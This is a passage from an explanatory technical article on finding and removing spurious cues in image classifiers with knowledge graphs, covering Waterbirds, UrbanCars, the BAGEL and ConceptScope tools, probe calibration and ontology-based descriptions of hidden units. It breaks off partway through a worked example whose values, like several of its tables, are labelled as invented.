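# Using knowledge graphs to find and remove spurious cues in trained classifiers

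## Spurious cues, concepts and knowledge graphs

An image classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a picture. Its developers run thousands of labelled pictures through a neural network and adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Because they don't write the classifier's rule themselves, it may not be the one they wanted. For example, a classifier meant to separate waterbirds from landbirds can get most photographs right from the background alone, because most photographs of waterbirds contain water. A classifier that does this will tend to label a duck in a wood as a landbird. The water is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in the training pictures but is not part of what "waterbird" means.

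One way to find and remove such cues is to use a knowledge graph, which is a set of named things joined by labelled relations, such as "duck – has part – webbed feet". The idea is that a graph linking labels to properties people can name should show that the classifier depends on water, and could then guide the retraining.

### Why training rewards the wrong cue

The usual training method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the parameters $\theta$ that give the smallest average loss over $n$ training examples:

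$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. The formula has no term for why a prediction is right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that the network receives pictures and labels but no account of what makes a bird a waterbird, so it can use any property that lowers the loss. The survey also explains why the network often learns the unwanted property, which may be simpler to learn or less noisy. For example, a lake fills half the frame, while a bill is small and sometimes points away from the camera.

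Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out the effect exactly for a simple linear classifier. Each input has one property that defines the label and several that merely accompany it, all independent of one another once the label is known. If a property agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of cases, logistic regression with unlimited data gives it a weight of $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. Suppose the background agrees with the label 95% of the time and the visible shape of the bill 90% of the time. The background then gets a weight of $\log 19\approx 2.9$ and the bill $\log 9\approx 2.2$. For a waterbird photographed on land, the two contributions have opposite signs, the total is about −0.7, and the classifier answers "landbird". The classifier is working as it should, since the background is the better evidence in this collection. Alavi also shows that gradient descent still gives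 weight to both properties when both agree with the label every time, so noiseless data would not solve the problem. These figures are only a guide to what happens in a deep network, which is not linear.

Developers normally check a classifier on pictures set aside at random from the same collection. Those pictures have the same 95% correlation, so a classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on them. Collecting more pictures from the same source does not help. Alavi notes, citing earlier work by Lin and colleagues, that two causal accounts can fit one training distribution equally well and still imply that different properties will stay reliable elsewhere. The missing information has to come from outside the data, in this case from somebody who knows birds, and a knowledge graph is one way to record it.

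### Features, concepts and probes

A *core feature* is a property that is part of what the label means, such as the shape of a bird's bill. A *spurious cue*, which many papers call a shortcut feature, is a non-core property that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Which features are core depends on the task. According to the survey, if the task were to classify habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious.

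Some of these cues reflect real patterns in the world, such as waterbirds living near water, while others enter when people collect the data. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a cue introduced during collection in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters with the name of a carton factory or its contact person. When Li and colleagues laid a similar watermark over every validation picture, the overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

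*Reliance* is how much a prediction changes when the cue changes and the core features stay fixed. The cleanest way to measure it is with a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that differ in one cue but have the same label and core features, such as images of the same duck pasted onto a lake and onto a forest. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, its reliance on the background for that duck is $p(y\mid x_{\text{lake}})-p(y\mid x_{\text{forest}})$. Counting only the cases where the predicted label changes is cruder and can miss reliance. Alavi describes a linear model in which two cues together override the core feature, although swapping either one alone changes no prediction.

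Pairs of this kind are hard to make for ordinary photographs, so Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) use a substitute in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer is a network that cuts the picture into patches, here 196. Kang and colleagues drop each patch in turn, record how far the network's confidence in the correct label falls, and divide the average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means the surroundings matter more than the object. The ratio does not show which part of the surroundings matters, which could be the water, a reed or the duck's own reflection.

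Naming a spurious cue requires a *concept*, a human-readable property such as "snow" or "striped" that an annotator can mark as present or absent in an input. To find out whether a network represents the concept "water", a researcher can train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activations (the numbers its hidden units produce for a picture) and predicts whether water is present. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the activations carry information about water, but the network may not rely on it, because information in the activations may have no effect on the output.

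A *knowledge graph* records how concepts relate to one another and to the labels, such as "zebra – has part – stripes". An *ontology* is a knowledge graph with formal class definitions and rules from which a program can draw inferences. For example, if an ontology defines a waterbird as any seabird or waterfowl and records that a mallard is a waterfowl, a program can infer that a mallard is a waterbird, although nobody entered that fact.

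### Four things called a graph

Papers in this area use the word "graph" for at least four different objects.

| Graph | Built from | What an edge means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| External ontology | Expert knowledge or a curated database | Someone asserts that a relation holds in the world | "waterbird – lives near – water" |
| Co-occurrence graph | Labels and concept marks on the training data | Two things appear together in the data at some measured rate | 95% of waterbird pictures contain water |
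| Graph of detectable concepts | A trained model and a set of probes | A probe can detect the concept in the model's activations for that label | A probe finds "water" when the input is a waterbird |
| Influence graph | The model's internal features | A change in one feature changes another feature, or the output | Suppressing a water-sensitive unit lowers the "waterbird" score |

A *class–concept graph* is a graph whose edges connect labels to concepts and have numerical values measured in the data or the model. The co-occurrence graph and the graph of detectable concepts can both take this form.

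Confusing these objects leads to wrong conclusions about what a classifier does. An ontology describes birds, independently of any classifier. A co-occurrence graph describes a set of photographs, and two networks trained on that set may use the water to very different degrees. Detectability shows what a model represents, but not whether the model relies on it. An influence graph comes closest to measuring reliance, but the influence may fade before it reaches the output, and researchers have to guess what the internal features represent.

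Comparing an ontology with the data also doesn't automatically separate core features from spurious ones. The carton watermark would stand out, because the data link it strongly to the label and no sensible ontology does, but only if somebody had included "watermark" in the list of concepts. Water is harder to classify because a good ontology of birds should connect waterbirds to water, so an edge in the ontology doesn't prove that a feature is core. Somebody has to decide which relations count towards the meaning of the label, such as "has part" but not "lives near".

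### Waterbirds

To test whether a method detects or removes a spurious cue, researchers need data in which they already know the cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the most widely used such dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

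Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the classifier does worst:

$$\min_{(y,a)}\ \Pr\big[f(x)=y \mid \text{label } y,\ \text{cue } a\big]$$

The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 1.2%. A classifier could misclassify every picture in this group and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy if the test pictures had the same proportions. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, and reweight the groups to the training proportions when they report an average. A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, it still scored 93.8% on average, but only 6.7% on its worst group. The size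 of any claimed improvement on Waterbirds therefore depends on how the baseline was trained.

The set has other flaws. If 56 pictures are 5% of the waterbirds, the training set has only about 1,100 waterbirds, under a quarter of the total, so waterbirds on land are harder to classify both because their class is rarer and because their background is unusual. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), citing Asgari and colleagues, also reports that three species labelled as waterbirds should be landbirds. According to the paper, these errors caused an odd result, in which two methods got higher worst-group accuracy on a deliberately shifted version of Waterbirds than on the original.

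### UrbanCars

Real photographs contain many cues, but Waterbirds has only one planted cue. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars with two planted cues. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background behind it and a second object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The urban backgrounds are alleys and crosswalks, and the country backgrounds are forest and field roads. The urban objects include fireplugs and stop signs, and the country objects are cows, horses and sheep. Each cue matches the car in 95% of training pictures, independently of the other, but neither cue is correlated with the car in the test set.

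Two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of object combine into eight groups. Each class has 4,000 training pictures, according to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023). Both cues mismatch the car in ten pictures per class (0.25%).

Worst-group accuracy is a poor summary here because the worst group is nearly always one where both cues mismatch. Li and colleagues instead measure how far accuracy falls below in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training set. The *background gap* is the fall when only the background mismatches the car, and the *co-occurring-object gap* is the fall when only the object does. A third gap is the fall when both mismatch. In the table below, the training shares are real and **all the accuracies are invented**. The table assumes equal accuracy on urban and country cars.

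| | Training share | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 90.25% | 98% | 98% |
| Only background mismatches | 4.75% | 80% | 95% |
| Only object mismatches | 4.75% | 90% | 62% |
| Both mismatch | 0.25% | 40% | 40% |
| In-distribution accuracy | | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| Background gap | | −16.6 | −1.0 |
| Co-occurring-object gap | | −6.6 | −34.0 |
| Gap for both | | −56.6 | −56.0 |
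| Worst-group accuracy | | 40% | 40% |

A and B have the same worst-group accuracy. The separate gaps show that A's errors come mainly from backgrounds and B's from objects, so the two would need different repairs.

For a real ResNet-50 with standard training, Li and colleagues measured an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6% and gaps of −15.3 points for the background, −11.2 for the object and −69.2 for both. Accuracy is therefore only 28.4% when both cues mismatch, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The combined drop is also far larger than the sum of the two single drops, and Alavi's linear model offers a possible explanation. In that model, two equally strong cues cancel when only one mismatches, so the car itself determines the prediction. When both mismatch, the car has to outweigh the two cues together. If each cue is right 95% of the time, this requires a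 core feature that is right more than 99.7% of the time. The same arithmetic explains how fixing one cue can amplify the effect of another.

A gap measures reliance only indirectly, because it compares accuracy on different sets of cars. The test set is also small. The supplement lists 500 pictures, about 62 per group, so one picture changes a group's accuracy by 1.6 points, while *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports 1,000 pictures. That paper also uses UrbanCars to make true counterfactual pairs. The pictures consist of separate layers, so it can replace the background without changing the car, its pose, its size or the neighbouring object.

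### The five steps

Using a graph to repair a classifier involves five steps, and many studies carry out only one of them.

1. **Build.** Construct the graph of labels and concepts, and mark the edges that look suspect, such as the one between "waterbird" and "water".
2. **Confirm.** Change the water, hold the bird fixed and measure how far the prediction moves. If it hardly moves, the edge was a false alarm, however strong the correlation in the data.
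3. **Retrain.** Alter the training data, the loss or the model's weights so that the classifier depends less on the confirmed cue.
4. **Test the target.** Measure reliance on the water again, with pictures that played no part in the retraining. A rise in accuracy is not enough, because it can have other causes.
5. **Test everything else.** Compare the old and new models on other classes, other features and individual pictures. An input that the old model classified correctly and the changed model gets wrong is a *negative flip*. Average accuracy can hide these completely: fifty new mistakes and fifty new successes leave it where it was.

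## Building a class–concept graph and marking suspect cues

Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025) introduced BAGEL (Bias Analysis with a Graph for global Explanation Layers) in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*. The tool draws a graph linking a classifier's labels to a list of concepts, and colours each edge according to whether the association appears in the training data, in the network's activations or in both. Their study covers only the first of the five steps. They built the graph and pointed out suspect edges, but they didn't test whether changing a cue changed the predictions, and they didn't retrain any classifiers.

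### How BAGEL builds the graph

The procedure needs a trained classifier, its pictures and a list of concepts $c_1,\dots,c_K$. The first step is to mark each concept as present or absent in each picture. Two of the five datasets in the study came with marks from annotators. For the other three, Chorna and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. They gave CLIP the name of each concept and used its output as the mark, so any error CLIP makes about a concept such as "forest" carries into the graph.

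The next step is to count how often each concept appears in each class. If $N_{y_i}$ is the number of pictures with label $y_i$, and $N_{y_i,c_k}$ is the number of those that contain concept $c_k$, the frequency in the data is

$$p_{\text{data}}(c_k\mid y_i)=\frac{N_{y_i,c_k}}{N_{y_i}}$$

BAGEL then estimates a matching number from the network. At layer $\ell$, each unit $u$ of a convolutional network produces an activation $a_{\ell,u}(x,p)$ at every position $p$ in the picture $x$. BAGEL averages these over all positions:

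$$\phi_{\ell,u}(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}a_{\ell,u}(x,p)$$

This gives one number per unit, which makes layers of different shapes comparable, but it discards where in the picture the unit was active. A logistic probe $g_\ell^{(k)}$ takes these numbers and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for concept $c_k$. The model's figure for a class is the mean output over the pictures in that class:

$$p_{\text{model}}^{(\ell)}(c_k\mid y_i)=\underset{x\text{ with label }y_i}{\operatorname{mean}}\ g_\ell^{(k)}\big(\phi_\ell(x)\big)$$

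BAGEL compares both figures with a threshold $\tau$, which is 0.5 unless the user changes it.

| Edge | Data | Model | How Chorna and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | at least $\tau$ | at least $\tau$ | The data and the network share the association |
| Blue | at least $\tau$ | below $\tau$ | The network did not learn an association in the data |
| Red | below $\tau$ | at least $\tau$ | The network has an association that the data lack |
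| Light grey | below $\tau$ | below $\tau$ | Weak or irrelevant |

The published definitions require only that the model's figure pass or miss the threshold at some layer, so an edge can be green at one layer and blue at another. The user avoids this ambiguity by viewing one layer at a time.

### An invented example

Suppose a classifier separates wolves from huskies, and BAGEL produces these figures for the class "wolf" at one layer. **All the numbers are invented.**

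| Concept | Data | Model | Colour at 0.5 | Colour at 0.6 | Colour at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.62 | 0.71 | green | green | red |
| Forest | 0.35 | 0.58 | red | grey | grey |

At the default threshold, the forest edge looks like something the network made up. At 0.6 it disappears, and at 0.65 snow turns red instead, although neither the data nor the classifier has changed. BAGEL also offers a comparison that needs no threshold, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

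$$\mathrm{JS}=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,m)},\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_{\text{data}}+p_{\text{model}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If we treat each concept as either present or absent and use natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.07 for snow and 0.16 for forest.

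The edges also don't reflect how common a concept is in other classes. If snow appears in 62% of wolf pictures and 60% of husky pictures, snow hardly helps tell the two apart. If forest appears in 35% of wolf pictures and 21% of husky pictures, seeing a forest multiplies the odds of wolf over husky by about 1.7. Yet at a threshold of 0.6, the graph has an edge for snow and none for forest. Comparing frequencies between classes is therefore a better way to find cues that predict the label.

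The colours don't separate core features from spurious cues either. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water, so if a probe can detect the water, its edge is green, just like the edge to "webbed feet". Red edges mark associations below the threshold in the data, so a developer who inspected only those would miss this well-known shortcut.

### What the experiments found

Chorna and colleagues fine-tuned eight image networks on each dataset, from the small, early AlexNet to the much deeper ResNeXt101. Two datasets come from ImageNet, one of huskies and wolves and the other of kit foxes and red foxes. A third has a planted colour cue, with white dogs and black cats. The two datasets with annotators' marks are MonuMAI, which shows buildings in four architectural styles, and Derm7pt, which shows skin lesions described by dermatological criteria.

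The graph for huskies and wolves in the fourth block of DenseNet121 had red edges to "forest", "mountain" and "wood". Chorna and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted to the backgrounds. The fox graph, for a ResNet50, was mostly green, with blue edges to "grassland" and "white underside" and red edges to "brown" and "forest". Their probes tended to detect colours and textures in earlier layers and parts of objects in deeper ones.

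Chorna and colleagues then compared BAGEL with two other methods. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) trains a linear probe for a concept and measures how the score for a class changes when the activations move in the probe's direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations using many units, only a few of which are active at once. They named each unit after the most prominent concept in the pictures that activated it most.

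The table scores each method by recall, the share it returned of the five concepts most biased towards one class in the data. Each score is the mean over the eight networks, with the method at its best layer, calculated from the paper's results for individual networks. BAGEL appears twice because it can rank concepts by F1, which measures agreement after applying the threshold, or by the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

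| Dataset | TCAV | Sparse autoencoder | BAGEL (F1) | BAGEL (JS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| MonuMAI | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Kit fox and red fox | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Husky and wolf | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Derm7pt | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The paper's own summary differs in four places. It lists TCAV at 0.885, the autoencoder at 0.650 and BAGEL with JS at 0.883 for MonuMAI, and BAGEL with F1 at 0.500 for the foxes.

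Chorna and colleagues conclude that BAGEL outperforms TCAV, which they call less stable. These figures support that only in part. BAGEL with F1 beats TCAV on two datasets and loses on three, and it averages 0.78 across all five, compared with 0.79 for TCAV. There are only five concepts to find, so each one found or missed changes a network's score by 0.2. The paper lists ten concepts for cats and dogs, so picking five of them at random would score 0.5 on average.

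Recall is also the wrong measure for finding shortcuts, because the correct answers come from the data rather than from the network. If most husky pictures contain snow but a network ignores it, a method that correctly leaves snow out will lose recall. Chorna and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a concept in a network's representations does not confirm that the network uses it to decide, and that biases in the dataset may not affect the model at all.

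The cats-and-dogs dataset could have been a better test because its colour cue was planted, but the concepts listed for it are traits such as "furry", "whiskered" and "floppy-eared", and none are colours. The list for huskies and wolves also describes only the animals. It omits "forest", "mountain" and "wood", so the graph with the three red edges must also have used concepts outside the list.

### Why an uninformative probe can create an edge

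The red edges may have a duller explanation, which is an inference from the published method and not something Chorna and colleagues report. They trained the probes with balanced class weights, a common remedy when a concept is rare. If a concept appears in a fraction $\pi$ of all pictures, this remedy gives the pictures with the concept the same total weight as the pictures without it. The probe then behaves as if half the pictures contained the concept. If $q$ is the probability that an unweighted probe would output, the weighted probe outputs approximately $\tilde q$, where

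$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If a concept appears in 20% of the pictures in every class and a layer's activations carry no information about it, the best an unweighted probe can do is output 0.2 every time. The weighted probe outputs 0.5, which is the default threshold, so BAGEL draws a red edge from every class to a concept the layer doesn't represent.

The forest edge in the invented example could arise in a similar way. Suppose there are as many wolves as huskies, and forest appears in 35% of the wolf pictures and 21% of the husky pictures, or 28% overall. Suppose also that the layer separates wolves from huskies perfectly but contains no other information about forests. An unweighted probe would output 0.35 for every wolf. The weights multiply the odds by $0.72/0.28\approx2.57$, which raises the output to 0.58, the figure in the table. The same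 calculation gives 0.41 for huskies, so only the wolves get an edge.

The paper describes no recalibration. Chorna and colleagues chose the strength of each probe's regularisation, a penalty on large weights, by average precision. That measure depends only on how the probe ranks the pictures, so it doesn't reveal whether the outputs are all too high. Fitting the probes without class weights, or multiplying the odds of each output by $\pi/(1-\pi)$ before averaging, would remove most of the distortion. Either change would also show whether the red edges to "forest", "mountain" and "wood" remain.

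Even after the outputs are corrected, the model's figure can simply reproduce the data's figure. If a layer identifies the class, a well-calibrated probe's mean output for wolves equals the frequency of forest among wolves, whether or not the probe can tell one wolf picture from another. A more useful measure would be how well the probe separates wolves in forests from wolves elsewhere, because knowing the class doesn't help with that. A good score would still show only that the layer represents forests, not that the classifier relies on them, and probes can mislead in other ways that matter when confirming reliance.

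### Where the concepts come from

A graph can only mark cues on its list of concepts. According to De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, researchers typically get these lists from people, open knowledge graphs, language models or CLIP. They warn that concepts chosen in advance may not predict the label well, or may not be learnable from the available data. They are discussing classifiers that must predict through the concepts, but a list that misses the useful concepts is also poorly suited to finding shortcuts.

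Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, developed a way to get both the list and the example pictures from public knowledge graphs. They used three:

- WordNet is a database of English words, curated by linguists, that links general terms to more specific ones, such as "fruit" to "berry".
- Wikidata holds over 100 million items, each with a unique identifier, joined by properties such as "subclass of" and "part of".
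- ConceptNet contains common-sense statements about words. *ConceptNet 5.5* (2016) describes it as a graph with labelled and weighted edges, and one of its examples is that a net is used for catching fish.

The user enters a word and chooses a meaning. For "house", the system offers the building, the television drama, the music genre and the House of Representatives. After the user picks the building, the system shows example pictures and suggests broader concepts, such as "building", or narrower ones, such as "cottage". The system then collects pictures from Wikimedia Commons that editors have linked to the chosen Wikidata item or its subclasses. For bicycles, this produced 3,918 pictures, compared with 552 in Pascal VOC, a standard labelled collection.

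Tětková and colleagues trained probes on these pictures, usually with 200 that showed the concept and 200 that didn't. For five concepts, they also trained probes on Pascal VOC pictures. When each probe was tested on pictures from its own source, the Wikimedia probes were more accurate for four of the five concepts. In the later layers, Wikimedia probes were 65–85% accurate on Pascal VOC pictures for pretrained networks and 73–97% for fine-tuned ones, compared with 80–90% on Wikimedia pictures.

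Each linear probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and these directions agreed much less. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.7–0.85 when only the random pictures without the concept were changed. When the source of the pictures was changed from Wikimedia to Pascal VOC, it was 0.15–0.35 for pretrained networks and 0.2–0.5 for fine-tuned ones. So two researchers who both study "cat" may measure rather different things, and a class–concept graph needs to record where the examples of each concept came from.

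They also tested whether the networks' directions follow the structure of the graph. They took three specific concepts at a time, two from the same family and one from another, such as two fruits and a sport, and found the pair with the most similar directions. When the three included two fruits or two motor vehicles, that pair was the closest about 90% of the time. The figure was about 60% for two sports and about 10% for unrelated pairs. The networks therefore arrange concepts roughly as people do, at least for nouns of this kind. None of these experiments looked for a spurious cue.

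### Deciding what counts as core

Once the graph has its concepts, each edge must be marked as core or non-core. Relation types in the knowledge graph provide a first guess. When Tětková and colleagues extracted concepts from ConceptNet, they kept the relations "is a", "has a", "part of", "made of" and "has property", and left out others such as "used for" and "related to". They chose these relations to describe concepts, not to find shortcuts, but the same filter could produce a list of candidate core features, with everything else marked as suspect.

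The guess fails when a property of the object is itself the spurious cue. In BAGEL's cats and dogs data, the dogs are white and the cats are black. Fur colour is a property of the animal, so a "has property" edge would mark it as core, even though it is irrelevant to whether an animal is a dog. Typical properties can cause the same problem even when nobody has planted a cue in the data. A graph may well record that swans are white, and a classifier that relied on this would fail on black swans.

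Experts can make finer decisions about which features matter. MonuMAI's concepts link each style to particular elements, such as the horseshoe arch to Islamic architecture and the pointed arch to Gothic. Derm7pt's are features that dermatologists look for in a lesion. Such lists make the core features explicit, so anything else that predicts the label becomes suspect. But they don't include the suspect cues themselves, such as a ruler beside the lesion, so those need a separate list.

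Language models are cheaper than experts. Tětková and colleagues object that their answers are not always reliable or reproducible, but they had GPT-3 in mind, which is now several generations old. Storing the answers would make the list reproducible, though not necessarily correct. Alavi uses language models in a version of his repair method that starts from the classifier's mistakes. One step compares pictures that give the classifier trouble with ones it classifies correctly and confidently, and turns the differences into hypotheses about the context. A language model then discards any hypothesis about a property of the object, which would rule out "white fur" as well.

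### ConceptScope

Choosing and marking the concepts can also be automated. Earlier tools, such as ConBias (a method for repairing training data, covered in a later section), relied on human-curated lists. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) instead trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures and treated each of its units as a possible concept. They discarded units that were never strongly active or were active too often, which left 3,103 of 32,768. GPT-4o named the remaining units for about $7 in total.

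ConceptScope divides the concepts for each class into three types. *Target* concepts, such as a sea turtle's shell, are essential for recognising the class. *Context* concepts, such as a beach or open water, accompany the class but aren't needed when the target concepts are visible. *Bias* concepts are the context concepts that are unusually strong in that class. In ImageNet, about 75% of the leatherback turtles are on beaches and 15% are underwater, so the beach is a bias concept.

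To separate target from context, Choi and Lim cover up the part of the picture where a concept is active, and then do the reverse, keeping only that part. Let $s(x)$ be the match between the whole picture $x$ and its label $y$, $s_{-c}(x)$ the match with concept $c$ covered, and $s_{+c}(x)$ the match when only $c$ is left. Averaging over the pictures with label $y$, they calculate

$$N=\underset{x}{\operatorname{mean}}\ \frac{s(x)}{s_{-c}(x)},\qquad S=\underset{x}{\operatorname{mean}}\ \frac{s_{+c}(x)}{s(x)}$$

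$N$ measures how necessary the concept is, $S$ measures how sufficient it is, and the alignment score is their average. In one picture of a freight car, covering the train lowered the match with the label from 0.25 to 0.20, and keeping only the train raised it to 0.27. That gives $N=1.25$, $S=1.08$ and an alignment score of about 1.17. Covering the railway tracks made almost no difference. A concept counts as target if its score exceeds the class mean by a chosen number of standard deviations. A context concept counts as bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above that of the other context concepts.

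The match in these formulas is CLIP's similarity score for the picture and the class name. ConceptScope therefore uses CLIP instead of an expert to determine what counts as a freight car, without using the classifier under examination. CLIP may itself have learned to associate seabirds with the sea. Choi and Lim tested this by pasting 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP's similarity to "albatross" was higher on ocean (0.281) than on forest (0.252). The alignment scores for "ocean" were still only 0.83 and 0.88 on the two backgrounds, well below those for "seabird" at 1.05 and 1.15, and ConceptScope correctly marked the ocean as context.

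Beyond that single class, Choi and Lim repeated the marking on three larger datasets, using CLIP models trained on three different collections. The models' markings agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the models all learned from pictures and captions, so they could still share a bias.

ConceptScope did well at finding known spurious cues. In one test, each class had its own spurious attribute in the training data. For each attribute, Choi and Lim retrieved the ten test pictures where the corresponding bias concept was most active and counted how many contained the attribute. The share was 100% on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, as it was for two earlier methods. On NICO++, a harder dataset, it was 73–74%, against 60–67% for the best earlier method. In unannotated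 datasets, they found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class, including one that linked ice rinks to New York City.

These results describe the images and don't show that any classifier relies on the cues. The rule for bias compares a concept only with other concepts in the same class, so a concept common to many classes could pass it. Discarding the most active units at the start removes some such concepts.

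### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

Every automatic method above uses something from outside the training set, whether an editor's links, an expert's list or CLIP's earlier training. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) explains why something of this kind is unavoidable. The paper studies how to learn features whose relation to the label stays the same when conditions change. Many methods for this need the data divided into *environments*, or parts collected under different conditions. The paper shows that the task is impossible without such a division unless the researcher adds an assumption or further information.

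Suppose, for example, that a training set records two features of each bird picture, A and B. Each matches the label 95% of the time, and they are independent once the label is known. Swapping the names A and B leaves every frequency in the set unchanged.

Suppose the classifier could be deployed in either of two settings. In the first, A still matches the correct class 95% of the time and B only 50%. In the second, these rates are swapped. A classifier that uses only A is 95% accurate in the first setting and 50% in the second, and one that uses only B has the opposite results. One that uses both equally, and guesses when they disagree, is 72.5% accurate in each. No training method can do better than choose among such compromises, because the frequencies in the training data are the same whichever setting follows.

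The choice would be easy if we knew that A is the shape of the bill and B is the background. Data from different environments can also help. If the pictures come from two parks, and the background matches the label 95% of the time in one and 60% in the other, the background is an unstable cue. The result also limits what a class–concept graph can contribute. Frequencies from the training set contain nothing that the training method didn't already have, and a network trained on that set adds no outside evidence about which feature will keep predicting the label. Within the graph, only the marking of edges as core or non-core can resolve the ambiguity, and that marking has the least measurement behind it.

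### When context is legitimate evidence

A classifier shouldn't always ignore a cue marked as non-core. Alavi points out that when the core feature is noisy, the other features contain extra information about the label, so removing them lowers accuracy on pictures like those in training. His model also shows when removing them is still worthwhile. In the earlier example, the bill is right 90% of the time and the background 95%. The ordinary classifier follows the background whenever the two disagree, so it is right exactly as often as the background is. A classifier that uses only the bill is right 90% of the time everywhere. Removing the background lowers accuracy by five percentage points if the background stays as reliable as it was in training, and helps only if the background will be right less than 90% of the time where the classifier is used.

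Whether to mark a cue as suspect depends on the conditions expected where the classifier will be used, so the answer can differ between two users of the same classifier. A park with fixed cameras over one lake may have good reason to keep water as evidence when classifying birds, but an app for birdwatchers all over the world probably doesn't.

Whether a cue is suspect can also depend on the picture. Choi and Lim define context as unnecessary when the target concepts are present, but this doesn't settle how to treat context when, for example, a bird is too far away for its bill to be visible. They divided ImageNet's validation pictures by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, and tested 34 pretrained networks. When the target concepts were weak, the networks were more accurate on pictures with strong bias concepts than on pictures without them. Other differences between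 the two sets of pictures may explain part of the gap, but we would expect this pattern if context helps most when the object is hard to see. A graph could allow for this by attaching a condition to the edge, for example that water may count towards "waterbird" only when no identifying part of the bird is visible. Neither BAGEL nor ConceptScope has conditional edges.

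## Describing hidden units with an ontology

Unlike a probe, which starts from a concept, *concept induction* starts from one hidden unit. It collects pictures that activate the unit strongly and pictures that barely activate it, then searches an ontology for a logical description that fits the first group but not the second. If the search returned "contains a body of water" for a unit in a bird classifier, the developer would have a suspect cue without having to guess it first.

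Let $P$ be the pictures that activate the unit strongly, $N$ the pictures that barely activate it, and $K$ the ontology together with the recorded facts about each picture. The program looks for a description $E$ such that

$$K\models E(p)\ \text{for every } p\in P,\qquad K\not\models E(n)\ \text{for every } n\in N$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the statement follows logically from the ontology and the facts. Often no description separates the two sets perfectly, so the program can rank descriptions by *coverage*, the share of pictures they sort correctly:

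$$\text{coverage}(E)=\frac{|\{p\in P: K\models E(p)\}|+|\{n\in N: K\not\models E(n)\}|}{|P\cup N|}$$

### A small search by hand

Suppose a unit in a bird classifier responds to seven pictures as follows. **All the values are invented.**

| Picture | Objects marked | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | duck, lake | 9.6 |
| 2 | gull, ocean | 9.1 |
| 3 | swan, lake | 8.4 |
| 4 | gull, beach | 5.2 |
| 5 | duck, meadow | 1.5 |
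| 6 | sparrow, meadow | 0.8 |
| 7 | woodpecker, forest | 0.3 |

The studies below count a picture as strongly activating if it reaches 80% of the unit's maximum, here 7.68, and as barely activating if it reaches no more than 20%, here 1.92. Pictures 1–3 therefore form $P$, pictures 5–7 form $N$, and picture 4 drops out. The ontology records that ducks, gulls and swans are waterbirds, that all the animals here are birds, and that lakes and oceans are bodies of water. The search begins with a description that fits everything and tries narrower ones:

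| Description | Fits in $P$ | Fits in $N$ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3/6 |
| Contains a bird | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3/6 |
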